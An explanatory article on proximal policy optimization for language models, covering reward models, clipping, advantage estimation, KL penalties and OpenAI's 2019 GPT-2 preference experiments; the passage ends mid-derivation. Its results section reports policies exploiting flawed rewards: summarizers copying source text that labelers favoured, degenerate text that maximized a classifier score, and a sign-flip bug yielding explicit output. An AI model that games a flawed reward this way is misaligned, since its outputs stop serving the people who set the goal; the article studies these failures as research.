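# Proximal policy optimization for language models, from human-feedback fine-tuning to reasoning training

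## How PPO trains a language model

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. Such algorithms let a system act, score the outcome with a number called the reward, and make higher-scoring actions more probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO at OpenAI and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), also from OpenAI, used it to train language models on rewards learned from human judgments, and OpenAI continued to use PPO for this through 2022. Other groups then used all or part of the method to train models on problems whose answers a program can check. They changed some parts and dropped others, some of which have since been brought back.

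### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). To produce a response, the software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end token. In reinforcement learning terms, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the language model itself, with weights $\theta$, treated as a rule for choosing that token. A rollout is one complete response sampled during training, together with its reward.

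Compared with a walking robot, this is an odd environment. Nothing unpredictable happens in it: the next state is always the old text with one more token on the end, so all the randomness comes from the sampling. The reward usually arrives only once, after the last token, and every earlier step earns zero. (Most human-feedback recipes also subtract a per-token KL penalty, a charge for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model.)

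When the only reward comes at the end, the whole response can also be treated as a single action. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, describes the setup as a "bandit environment" in which the model receives a prompt, responds, and gets one reward, and the episode ends. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also treats the whole response as the action, and adds that implementers usually set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, so that rewards further in the future count in full. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, use the token-by-token description instead.

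A response can be treated as a single action or as a series of actions, one per token. The total reward is the same either way, but the two descriptions suggest different algorithms. One number is enough to judge a single action. When each token is an action, the algorithm can also estimate which tokens helped and which hurt, and at least half of PPO's machinery exists to do this.

### Two sources of reward

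The older source of reward is human comparison. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers then take a language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, and train this reward model to agree with the annotators. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give the loss for one comparison as

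$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r_\phi$ the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher, the model puts the probability of the annotator's choice at 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Only the difference counts. Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

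The training program uses only the reward model's score at the end token. The model also outputs a number at every earlier position, but these numbers are not scores for the partial response. Huang and colleagues found that they were almost always negative, even when the final score was positive.

The newer source of reward is answer checking, or verifiable reward. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs tests on submitted code, and returns a positive reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This removes the reward model and its errors. The rest of PPO changes little, since either source supplies one number per response.

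### From reward to gradient

Training should raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$ over prompts and sampled responses. Ordinary backpropagation cannot do this directly, because drawing a token is a discrete step with no derivative, and a unit test has no derivative either. Policy gradient methods get around the obstacle with an identity from calculus, $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. Applied to the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ of a whole response, it gives

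$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

for a given prompt. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

In practice this means sampling some responses and raising the log-probability of each token in proportion to the reward its response received, which does not require the derivative of $R$.

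The estimate is right on average and very noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, every token in a successful response gets the same push, the useful step and the irrelevant aside alike, while a failed response contributes nothing. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$, a number that may depend on the text so far but not on the token about to come. The subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1 whatever the weights are:

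$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The usual choice of baseline is the value $V(s_t)$, the average reward the policy would collect if it continued from this point. Write $Q(s_t, a_t)$ for the average reward after a particular token. The advantage of that token is then

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t),$$

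or how much better the token is than what the policy does on average. Take a prompt that the policy solves nine times in ten, and use 0.9 as the baseline. A correct response now counts as +0.1 and a wrong one as −0.9, so the rare failure moves the weights much more than yet another success. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that weighting by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible.

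The true advantage is never available, so every algorithm in this family must estimate it. PPO trains a second network to predict $V$. GRPO, the best-known alternative, uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt instead.

### The clipped objective

Sampling responses is slow, and it would be wasteful to discard a batch after one small update. PPO takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer quite the one that produced the data. The correction is a probability ratio for each token,

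$$\rho_t = \frac{p_t^{\text{now}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}},$$

where $p_t^{\text{now}}$ is the probability the current policy gives the token, and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is the probability it had under the policy that generated the batch. Maximizing the average of $\rho_t A_t$ gives the ordinary policy gradient at the start, when every ratio is 1. Further on, nothing restrains it. If a token has a positive advantage, the objective keeps growing as the ratio grows, and the optimizer will push that token's probability as far as it can on the strength of one noisy sample.

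The answer in the 2017 paper was to maximize this instead:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$ and any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$. The suggested value of $\epsilon$ is 0.2.

Suppose a token with an advantage of +0.5 had probability 0.20 when the policy generated it and has probability 0.26 after a few gradient steps. The ratio is now 1.3. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65, the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.60, and the minimum is 0.60. Because the ratio is already above the limit of 1.2, a small change in the weights does not alter this minimum, so its gradient is zero and the token contributes nothing to this step.

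If the same token instead has an advantage of −0.5, the two terms become −0.65 and −0.60. The minimum is −0.65, the unclipped term, so the gradient is nonzero and pushes the token's probability back down. PPO takes the minimum so that a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved too far in the direction that matches its advantage, but is still corrected if it has moved the wrong way. When the advantage is negative, the token stops contributing at ratios below 0.8.

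Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability ratio above 1.2, but the ratio can still go higher. The same weights determine every token's probability, so updates driven by other tokens can raise this one's ratio to 1.4, and nothing in the objective will bring it back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.70 for $\epsilon = 0.3$. The best version that replaced clipping with a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, lowered by one task on which training ended far worse than random behavior. These results are good evidence that repeated steps on one batch need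 some restraint, but weak evidence for using 0.2 in particular on a language model, since the policies tested were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

How much the clip affects training also depends on how many gradient steps are taken on each batch. Lambert describes one to four as common. With one step, every ratio equals 1, so the clip never acts and PPO reduces to the plain policy gradient. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, which randomly disables units during training, to ensure that the ratio starts at 1. With dropout on, the same weights would give different probabilities on two passes over the same text.

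The clip and the KL penalty are easy to confuse because both keep the policy close to another policy. The clip measures distance from the policy that generated the current batch, so the point of comparison changes with every batch. The KL penalty measures distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model that normally stays fixed.

### Generalized advantage estimation

That leaves the estimate of $A_t$. PPO borrows it from the 2015 paper, where it carries the name generalized advantage estimation (GAE). It starts from the one-step error of the value predictions,

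$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward received right after token $t$, and the value after the last token is 0. The error compares the prediction before a token with the reward plus the prediction after it. GAE then adds up the present and later errors with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. Code usually computes the sum backwards from the end of the response, as $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat{A}_{t+1}$.

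For a four-token response with $\gamma = 1$ and a final reward of 1, the value network might predict 0.5 before the first token, then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 before the next three.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before the token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reward after the token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One-step error (advantage at λ = 0) | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
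| Advantage at λ = 0.95 | 0.442 | 0.361 | 0.590 | 0.200 |
| Advantage at λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The one-step errors are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel in the sum, so each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction at that token, which gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Calculated backwards from the last token, the advantages at $\lambda = 0.95$ are 0.2 for the fourth token, 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.59 for the third, −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.59 ≈ 0.361 for the second, and 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.361 ≈ 0.442 for the first.

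The second token shows how the choice of $\lambda$ can reverse an update. The value network's predicted reward fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after this token, which marks it as a mistake by the network's estimate. At $\lambda = 0$, the update uses only this drop and makes the token less likely. At $\lambda = 1$, it compares the response's actual reward with the earlier prediction of 0.6, and makes the token more likely because the response succeeded. For these numbers, the sign of the advantage flips at $\lambda \approx 0.41$.

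The best choice of $\lambda$ depends on how accurate the value network is. If its predictions were exact, the one-step error would equal the true advantage, since appending a token to a text involves no chance, and $\lambda = 0$ would be ideal. With an inaccurate network, $\lambda = 0$ biases the gradient by building the network's mistakes into it. Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes this bias however poor the predictions are, but it adds variance, because each token's advantage then depends on all the random sampling that follows it. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more dangerous. More samples average out the noise, whereas a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution however much data there is.

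GAE can also be read as a weighted average of advantage estimates that look different numbers of steps ahead. The longest runs all the way to the real reward. The shorter ones bootstrap, meaning they use the value network's prediction at the step where they stop in place of the reward that follows. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the weights for responses of finite length. For the first of the four tokens, the estimates that look one, two, three and four steps ahead are 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.95$ their weights are 0.05, 0.0475, 0.045 and 0.857, which again gives 0.442. The real outcome has 86 percent of the weight here, but its share falls as responses get longer, which became a problem once models wrote long answers.

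In the 2015 experiments on simulated walking robots and a pole-balancing task, values of $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. For teaching a two-legged figure to stand up, 0.96 and 1 worked about equally well. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for language models, though nothing in the derivation makes that value specific to text.

### Training the value network

The value network (many papers call it the critic) is usually a transformer with a value head, a single linear layer that turns the hidden state at each token into one predicted number. It learns by regression, with the squared error

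$$L^{\text{VF}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{V}_t)^2\big].$$

The simplest target $\hat{V}_t$ is the reward that followed. In the example, this target is 1 at every token, so the four squared errors are 0.25, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.04, and training nudges all four predictions upward. The other common target is the GAE advantage plus the old prediction, which at $\lambda = 0.95$ gives about 0.942, 0.961, 0.99 and 1. Schulman and colleagues tried both targets on their robots and noticed no difference in performance.

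PPO has to compute a batch's advantages before it updates the value network on that batch. If the network first fitted the batch perfectly, every one-step error would be zero, and so would the advantages and the policy gradient.

The InstructGPT team initialized the value network from the reward model, which it resembles, but the two have different functions. The reward model scores a finished response and stays fixed throughout this phase. The value network estimates, partway through a response, how well the current policy is likely to do, so its target changes as the policy improves.

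### Four networks and one iteration

A full PPO run on human preferences involves four networks. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe how much memory each one uses in *HybridFlow*, and Zheng and colleagues describe a typical way to initialize them.

| Network | Usual starting point | Job | Held in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Model fine-tuned on example responses | Generates responses; learns | Weights, gradients, optimizer state |
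| Reference model | Same model, frozen | Supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | Weights only |
| Reward model | Model trained on comparisons, frozen | Scores finished responses | Weights only |
| Value network | Copy of the reward model | Predicts reward at each token; learns | Weights, gradients, optimizer state |

The value network is thus one of the two resource-intensive models in the table. It can also differ in size from the policy. Sheng and colleagues mention pairing a policy of 7 billion parameters with a value network and reward model of 70 billion each. Training that bases its reward on checked answers needs no reward model, and a run that drops the KL penalty can do without the reference model too.

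One iteration then goes as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy generates a response to each. The program stores the probability the policy gave to every sampled token; these are the denominators of the ratios.
2. The reward model or the answer checker scores each response. The reference model and the value network each make one pass over the text, giving the probabilities for the KL penalty and the value predictions.
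3. The program combines score and penalty into per-token rewards and runs the backward GAE sum to get advantages and value targets. Many implementations also whiten the advantages, rescaling them across the batch to mean zero and unit variance.
4. It splits the batch into minibatches. On each one it takes a gradient step on the clipped objective for the policy and a step on the squared error for the value network. It may go through the batch more than once.
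5. The updated policy becomes the new "old" policy, and the next batch of prompts comes in.

Zheng and colleagues sampled 128 responses at a time and trained on them in minibatches of 32, so each pass through the batch took four updates.

Most of the training time goes into step 1, because a network can score a finished text in a single pass but has to generate text one token at a time. In *RLHFSpec*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured generation at more than 68.4 percent of total training time. Sheng and colleagues report 58.9 percent for generation and policy training together in their own system, so the share depends heavily on the engineering. Uneven response lengths slow generation further, because much of the hardware sits idle while the last few long responses finish. In a million real chatbot conversations that Wang and colleagues examined, the median response was 378 tokens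 long and the 95th percentile was 1,373.

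## The first recipe: GPT-2 in 2019

Ziegler and colleagues applied PPO to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict text from web pages. They chose four tasks. In two, the model continued a short excerpt from a book, and human labelers favored continuations that were "positive and happy" in one task and "vividly descriptive" in the other. In the remaining two, the model summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

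"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" was motivated by both capability and safety. On capability, it argued that supervised training alone cannot correct the mistakes a model makes when it generates its own text, and that reinforcement learning on automatic scores is not enough either. ROUGE, for example, counts the overlap between a summary and a reference summary written by a person, and training a model to maximize it can make the summaries worse. In the paper's view, the goal of dialogue is hard even to define without a human participant.

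The work also had a longer-term safety purpose. Several proposals for supervising AI on difficult questions require people and models to exchange complicated ideas in ordinary language. In one of these, debate, models argue and a person judges. Training a language model on human preferences was a step toward testing such proposals. OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), adds that this kind of training can include criteria like "don't lie", which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

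### Four-way comparisons and the reward model

Labelers hired through Scale AI read a prompt and four responses and picked the best one. Offering four responses instead of two gives more information for each prompt read. An earlier version used ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the policy changed.

The reward model $r$ learns from these choices with the loss

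$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right],$$

where $y_b$ is the response the labeler picked. (The paper prints this without the minus sign, which would turn it into something to maximize.) With two responses in place of four it becomes the pairwise loss given earlier. If all four scores are equal, the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 0.25 and the loss is 1.39. Raising the chosen score by 1 brings the probability to 0.475 and the loss to 0.74.

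The labels were noisy. Two labelers picked the same response on 38 percent of sentiment queries and 46 percent of TL;DR queries, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Two of the researchers agreed about 61 percent of the time, so part of the disagreement came from the tasks and part from the labelers.

The researchers trained the reward model on each label only once to limit overfitting. They also tried to have the reward model and the policy share one network. This failed because the policy trained on 2 million responses while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. Maintaining the reward model's performance took many passes over those labels, which made it overfit.

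Because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, Ziegler and colleagues normalized the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the starting model. According to Huang and colleagues, who reproduced the code in a 2023 post for Hugging Face, the program samples responses from the starting model, measures the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores, and from then on multiplies every score by a gain of $1/\sigma$ and adds a bias of $-\mu/\sigma$. If the raw scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a raw score of 5 becomes 1. The program calculates the gain and bias once before training the reward model and again afterwards.

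After normalization, a score of 1 means one standard deviation better than the starting model's average response. The KL penalty's strength, β, sets how much score is subtracted for a given amount of drift from the starting model. Without a fixed scale, the same β could be strict with one reward model and negligible with the next, and the runs that gathered labels during training retrained the reward model 19 times.

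### The KL penalty as part of the reward

PPO did not maximize the reward model's score by itself. It maximized

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\rho$ is the reference model. (This is the paper's notation; the $\rho$ here has nothing to do with the clipping ratio $\rho_t$.) Averaged over responses that the policy samples, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. For an individual response it can be negative, and then it adds to the reward.

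The paper lists three purposes for the KL term. It acts as an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping the choice of tokens varied. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In the two style tasks, it is also part of the task definition, because the labelers judged only style, leaving the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

Splitting the logarithm shows where these effects come from:

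$$R = r - \beta \log \pi + \beta \log \rho.$$

The term $-\beta \log \pi$ is the entropy bonus. The term $+\beta \log \rho$ rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. Samples published with "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" help separate the effects of the two terms. A model trained to maximize the output of a sentiment classifier with no KL penalty produced the same string of exclamation marks and repeated words, such as "easily easily easily", for three different prompts. A second model, trained with an entropy bonus but no reference model, produced slightly more varied gibberish ("Love this ride instantly"). Both averaged about +8 on the classifier, which corresponds to 99.97 percent confidence that the text is positive. The entropy bonus alone evidently did not keep the text readable, so the $\log \rho$ term must have done so.

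Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty would be needed even with a perfect reward model. If reward is all that counts, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response and never writes anything else. With the penalty, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

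which is the reference model with its probabilities tilted toward higher rewards. Suppose there are only two possible responses. The reference model gives the first a probability of 99 percent and the second 1 percent, and the second scores 1 point higher. At β = 1 the best policy writes the second response 2.7 percent of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so 99.6 percent of the time.

PPO only approximates this optimum. In a test with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues compared the trained policies with an estimate of the best reward possible at the same KL divergence. After 2 million responses, the number used in the main experiments, the policies' rewards were still well below this estimate. Longer training closed most of the gap.

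A simpler way to limit drift is to stop training when the KL divergence reaches a threshold. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites later evidence that an explicit KL penalty often has little advantage over early stopping, because at the same KL divergence it yields a higher score from the reward model but no more true reward. The gibberish samples are not evidence either way, since those runs used neither a KL penalty nor early stopping.

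In the code, the penalty applies token by token, and each token carries its own share of the log-ratio:

$$r_t = -\beta\big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \rho(a_t \mid s_t)\big) + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{at the last token} \\ 0 & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

Huang and colleagues give an example with the prompt "usually" and the three-token response ", he would". The table uses their log-probabilities, a score of 0.4 and β = 0.15.

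| | "," | "he" | "would" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
| Log-probability, policy | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
| Difference | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| KL term (−0.15 × difference) | 0.050 | 0.006 | −0.095 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Token reward | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 |

The policy gives "would" 1.9 times the probability that the reference model does, which reduces that token's reward by 0.095. It gives the first two tokens less probability than the reference model does, which adds a small bonus to the reward for each. The three rewards add up to 0.361, which is 0.4 minus 0.15 times the total difference of 0.261.

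The Hugging Face post omits the minus sign from the KL term. Without it, the rewards would be −0.050, −0.006 and 0.495, and the policy would earn more by drifting further. The formulas in the 2019 paper and in Korbak and colleagues both include the minus sign. The reproduction closely matched OpenAI's learning curves, so the error is probably in the post's text, not its code.

Because the KL term is part of the reward, it also affects the advantage estimates. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, a token's advantage is the sum of the rewards from that token onward, minus the value prediction. That sum is 0.361 for the comma, 0.311 for "he" and 0.305 for "would". The KL penalty for making "would" more likely therefore also lowers the advantages of the two tokens before it.

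The program treats the penalty as a fixed number, like the score, and does not differentiate it. For the plain log-ratio this gives the correct gradient on average, because the omitted term is the average of $\nabla \log \pi$, which is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline is harmless. Some later recipes put a KL estimate directly into the loss and differentiate it. With the plain log-ratio, the resulting gradient also averages zero, so it adds only noise and does not keep the policy close to the original model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) classes this combination as biased and reports that it was unstable in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the layout that puts the score at the end and spreads the penalty over the tokens as its usual one.

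### Adjusting β to a target

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. A policy that has drifted further can usually collect more reward, so a higher score might only mean more drift. For the style tasks the authors therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

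$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

If the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2 percent, from 0.150 to 0.153. If the divergence stays too high, β doubles after 35 batches. If it falls below the target, β shrinks and the policy can diverge more. The clip limits each change to 2 percent, so one unusual batch has little effect on β.

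The KL targets were 6 nats (units of KL divergence using natural logarithms) for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. Over a 24-token continuation, 10 nats means that the policy gives each token it samples about 1.5 times the probability the reference model does, as a geometric average. The factor for the whole continuation is about 22,000. Huang and colleagues report a starting β of 0.15 and a target of 6 nats for both style tasks.

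The summarization runs used no controller. There β stayed at 0.03 for TL;DR and 0.1 for CNN/Daily Mail.

In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert traces the controller to a variant in the original PPO paper that doubled or halved its penalty to keep the KL near a target, although that penalty measured distance from the previous policy. He adds that practitioners later returned to a small fixed β, or to no KL term at all in many recipes for reasoning models. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has deleted its version of the controller. The nano-verl documentation page *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* still lists an adaptive β as an option, but the KL penalty in the reward is off by default.

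### Training settings and the shared value head

For the style tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of books and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference model. For summarization, they started from the original GPT-2 and prompted it by adding "TL;DR:" after the text. They also lowered the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and made the same change to the reference model so that it would not count as drift.

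| Setting | Style tasks | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Responses sampled in training | 2 million | 2 million |
| Responses per batch | 1,024 | 512 |
| PPO epochs per batch | 4, one minibatch each | 4, one minibatch each |
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.07 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Discount factor γ | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout | None | None |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 (TL;DR), 0.5 (CNN/Daily Mail) |
| Response length | 24 tokens | Up to 75 tokens |
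| Fixed reward of −1 if there is | No full stop between tokens 16 and 24 | No newline between tokens 55 and 75 |

These settings imply about 1,950 batches and 7,800 gradient steps for a style run, and twice as many for summarization. All other settings kept the defaults from OpenAI's existing PPO code, which had been written for games and simulated robots. Those defaults include a λ of 0.95 and a clip range of 0.2.

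The last row of the table is there because labelers find it easier to compare responses that end at a natural break. The program therefore cut each continuation at the first full stop in the allowed range. A continuation with no full stop in that range received a reward of −1, whatever its content. On the normalized scale, that is one standard deviation below the starting model's average, which was enough to teach the policy to end its sentences within the range.

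The value function was a head on the policy's own transformer, so a run needed three large networks instead of four. But the same weights had to both choose tokens and predict rewards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's next paper on the method, used a separate network for the value function.

The value head's weights started at zero, so it initially predicted 0 for every token. Apart from the −1 rewards, these predictions were right on average, because the normalization had set the starting model's average score to 0 and there was no KL penalty yet. The penalty was exactly 0 because the policy and the reference model were still identical.

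### Results

The style tasks needed little data. With 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the fine-tuned model to the untuned one on 88 percent of excerpts for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. Each figure comes from 1,024 excerpts and the majority vote of three labelers. Using 20,000 comparisons made almost no difference. The model trained on 5,000 won against the one trained on 20,000 48 percent of the time on sentiment and 47 percent on descriptiveness. Labelers also preferred the model trained on human labels to one trained on the output of an existing classifier for Amazon reviews in 77 percent of contexts.

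The researchers pointed out a weakness in their evaluation. The labelers came from the same pool that had supplied the training data, so a high score shows that the policy learned what these labelers pick, which may differ from what the researchers wanted.

The two did differ in summarization. The main models used 60,000 comparisons, collected while the policy trained, and learned to copy. In their summaries, 71 percent of sentences on TL;DR and 98 percent on CNN/Daily Mail came word for word from the source. The table compares them with three other versions of the same GPT-2. The accuracy figures are the researchers' own judgments of 30 summaries per dataset, and each pair of numbers gives TL;DR first and CNN/Daily Mail second.

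| Model | Sentences copied whole | Accurate summaries, of 30 | How often labelers preferred the PPO-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 4%, 8% | 6, 6 | 96%, 91% |
| Supervised on reference summaries | 3%, 16% | 8, 19 | 97%, 80% |
| Supervised, then PPO | 6%, 30% | 11, 20 | 80%, 74% |
| PPO only | 71%, 98% | 26, 29 | – |

Copying made the summaries accurate. The other models paraphrased, often badly, swapping names or merging unrelated sentences. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy but none about copying, so summaries that copied the source met the instructions.

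That does not explain everything, because labelers also preferred the copied summaries to the human-written reference summaries, 96 percent of the time on TL;DR and 84 percent on CNN/Daily Mail. They even preferred a program that took the first three sentences of the source to the trained model. The researchers thought the reference summaries were better. Their explanation was that labelers wanted to work quickly, and that checking whether a summary copies its source is much faster than checking whether it is right. The ROUGE ranking was different. The model with supervised training followed by PPO scored highest of the four on both datasets, and the PPO-only model scored below the supervised one.

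The fine-tuned model copied selectively. On TL;DR, it began its summary with the first three words of the post 28.3 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post began with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". The untuned model never copied such greetings, so this selectivity is not evidence that the reward model had learned anything subtler than a preference for copying.

PPO had raised the reward here as intended, but the reward itself was flawed. The KL penalty did little to prevent copying, because a sentence copied from a news article is good English.

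The benefit of collecting labels during training is less certain. Labelers preferred models trained this way to ones trained on 60,000 labels from the starting model alone, by 64 to 36 on TL;DR and 65 to 35 on CNN/Daily Mail. But the authors warned that runs varied a lot and that the ROUGE gap between the two methods might be mostly noise. On TL;DR, the model with 60,000 labels won only 40 percent of comparisons against the one with 30,000. Collecting labels mid-run also made the software fragile and let poor labels into the reward model before anyone noticed. In future work, the authors planned to alternate between collecting a large batch of labels and training on it with the reward model frozen.

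### The sign-flip bug

During the project, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward and also the sign of the KL penalty within it. If $K$ is the log-ratio in the KL term, the intended reward is $r - \beta K$. Reversing only the overall sign would have given $-r + \beta K$, which rewards both low scores and movement away from ordinary language, and would normally have produced nonsense. Because the penalty's sign was reversed too, the policy in effect maximized $-r - \beta K$. It was therefore trained to get the lowest scores it could while staying close to the reference model.

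The instructions for the sentiment task told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful it was. The reward model had learned this, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the prompt. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a 2024 video script about the incident, suggests that the cause could have been a single deleted minus sign in code used in two places, but OpenAI has never published the exact error.

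In the run with the bug, the KL penalty worked but the reward had the wrong sign, so the text stayed fluent while its content became the kind the reward model scored lowest. The gibberish samples came from a run with the correct reward but no KL penalty. In terms of the earlier formula, the bug changed the best policy from $\rho\, e^{r/\beta}$ to $\rho\, e^{-r/\beta}$, which tilts the same reference model in the opposite direction. The KL term keeps a model's output close to natural text equally well whether the goal is good or terrible. This is only one accident, though, and the paper gives no samples or measurements from the run.

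The authors were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. They proposed a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which any factory worker can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any labeler who saw what the model was writing halt the training.

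## Summarization in 2020: a separate value network

The GPT-2 summarizers had learned to copy because labelers picked copied text. In OpenAI's follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Nisan Stiennon, Long Ouyang and colleagues kept PPO, the KL penalty and the Reddit TL;DR posts, but changed how they gathered labels. As planned in 2019, they alternated between collecting comparisons and retraining the reward model. They also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73 percent.

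The models were larger, in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters. PPO started from a model fine-tuned on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and this supervised model also served as the reference model. The main change to PPO was to make the value function a separate transformer.

### Why the value function needed its own weights

In the GPT-2 runs, a value head with weights $w$ computed the prediction $V = w \cdot h_t$ from the same hidden state $h_t$ that gave the next-token probabilities. The gradient of the squared value error with respect to the hidden state is

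$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h_t}(V - \hat{V})^2 = 2\,(V - \hat{V})\,w,$$

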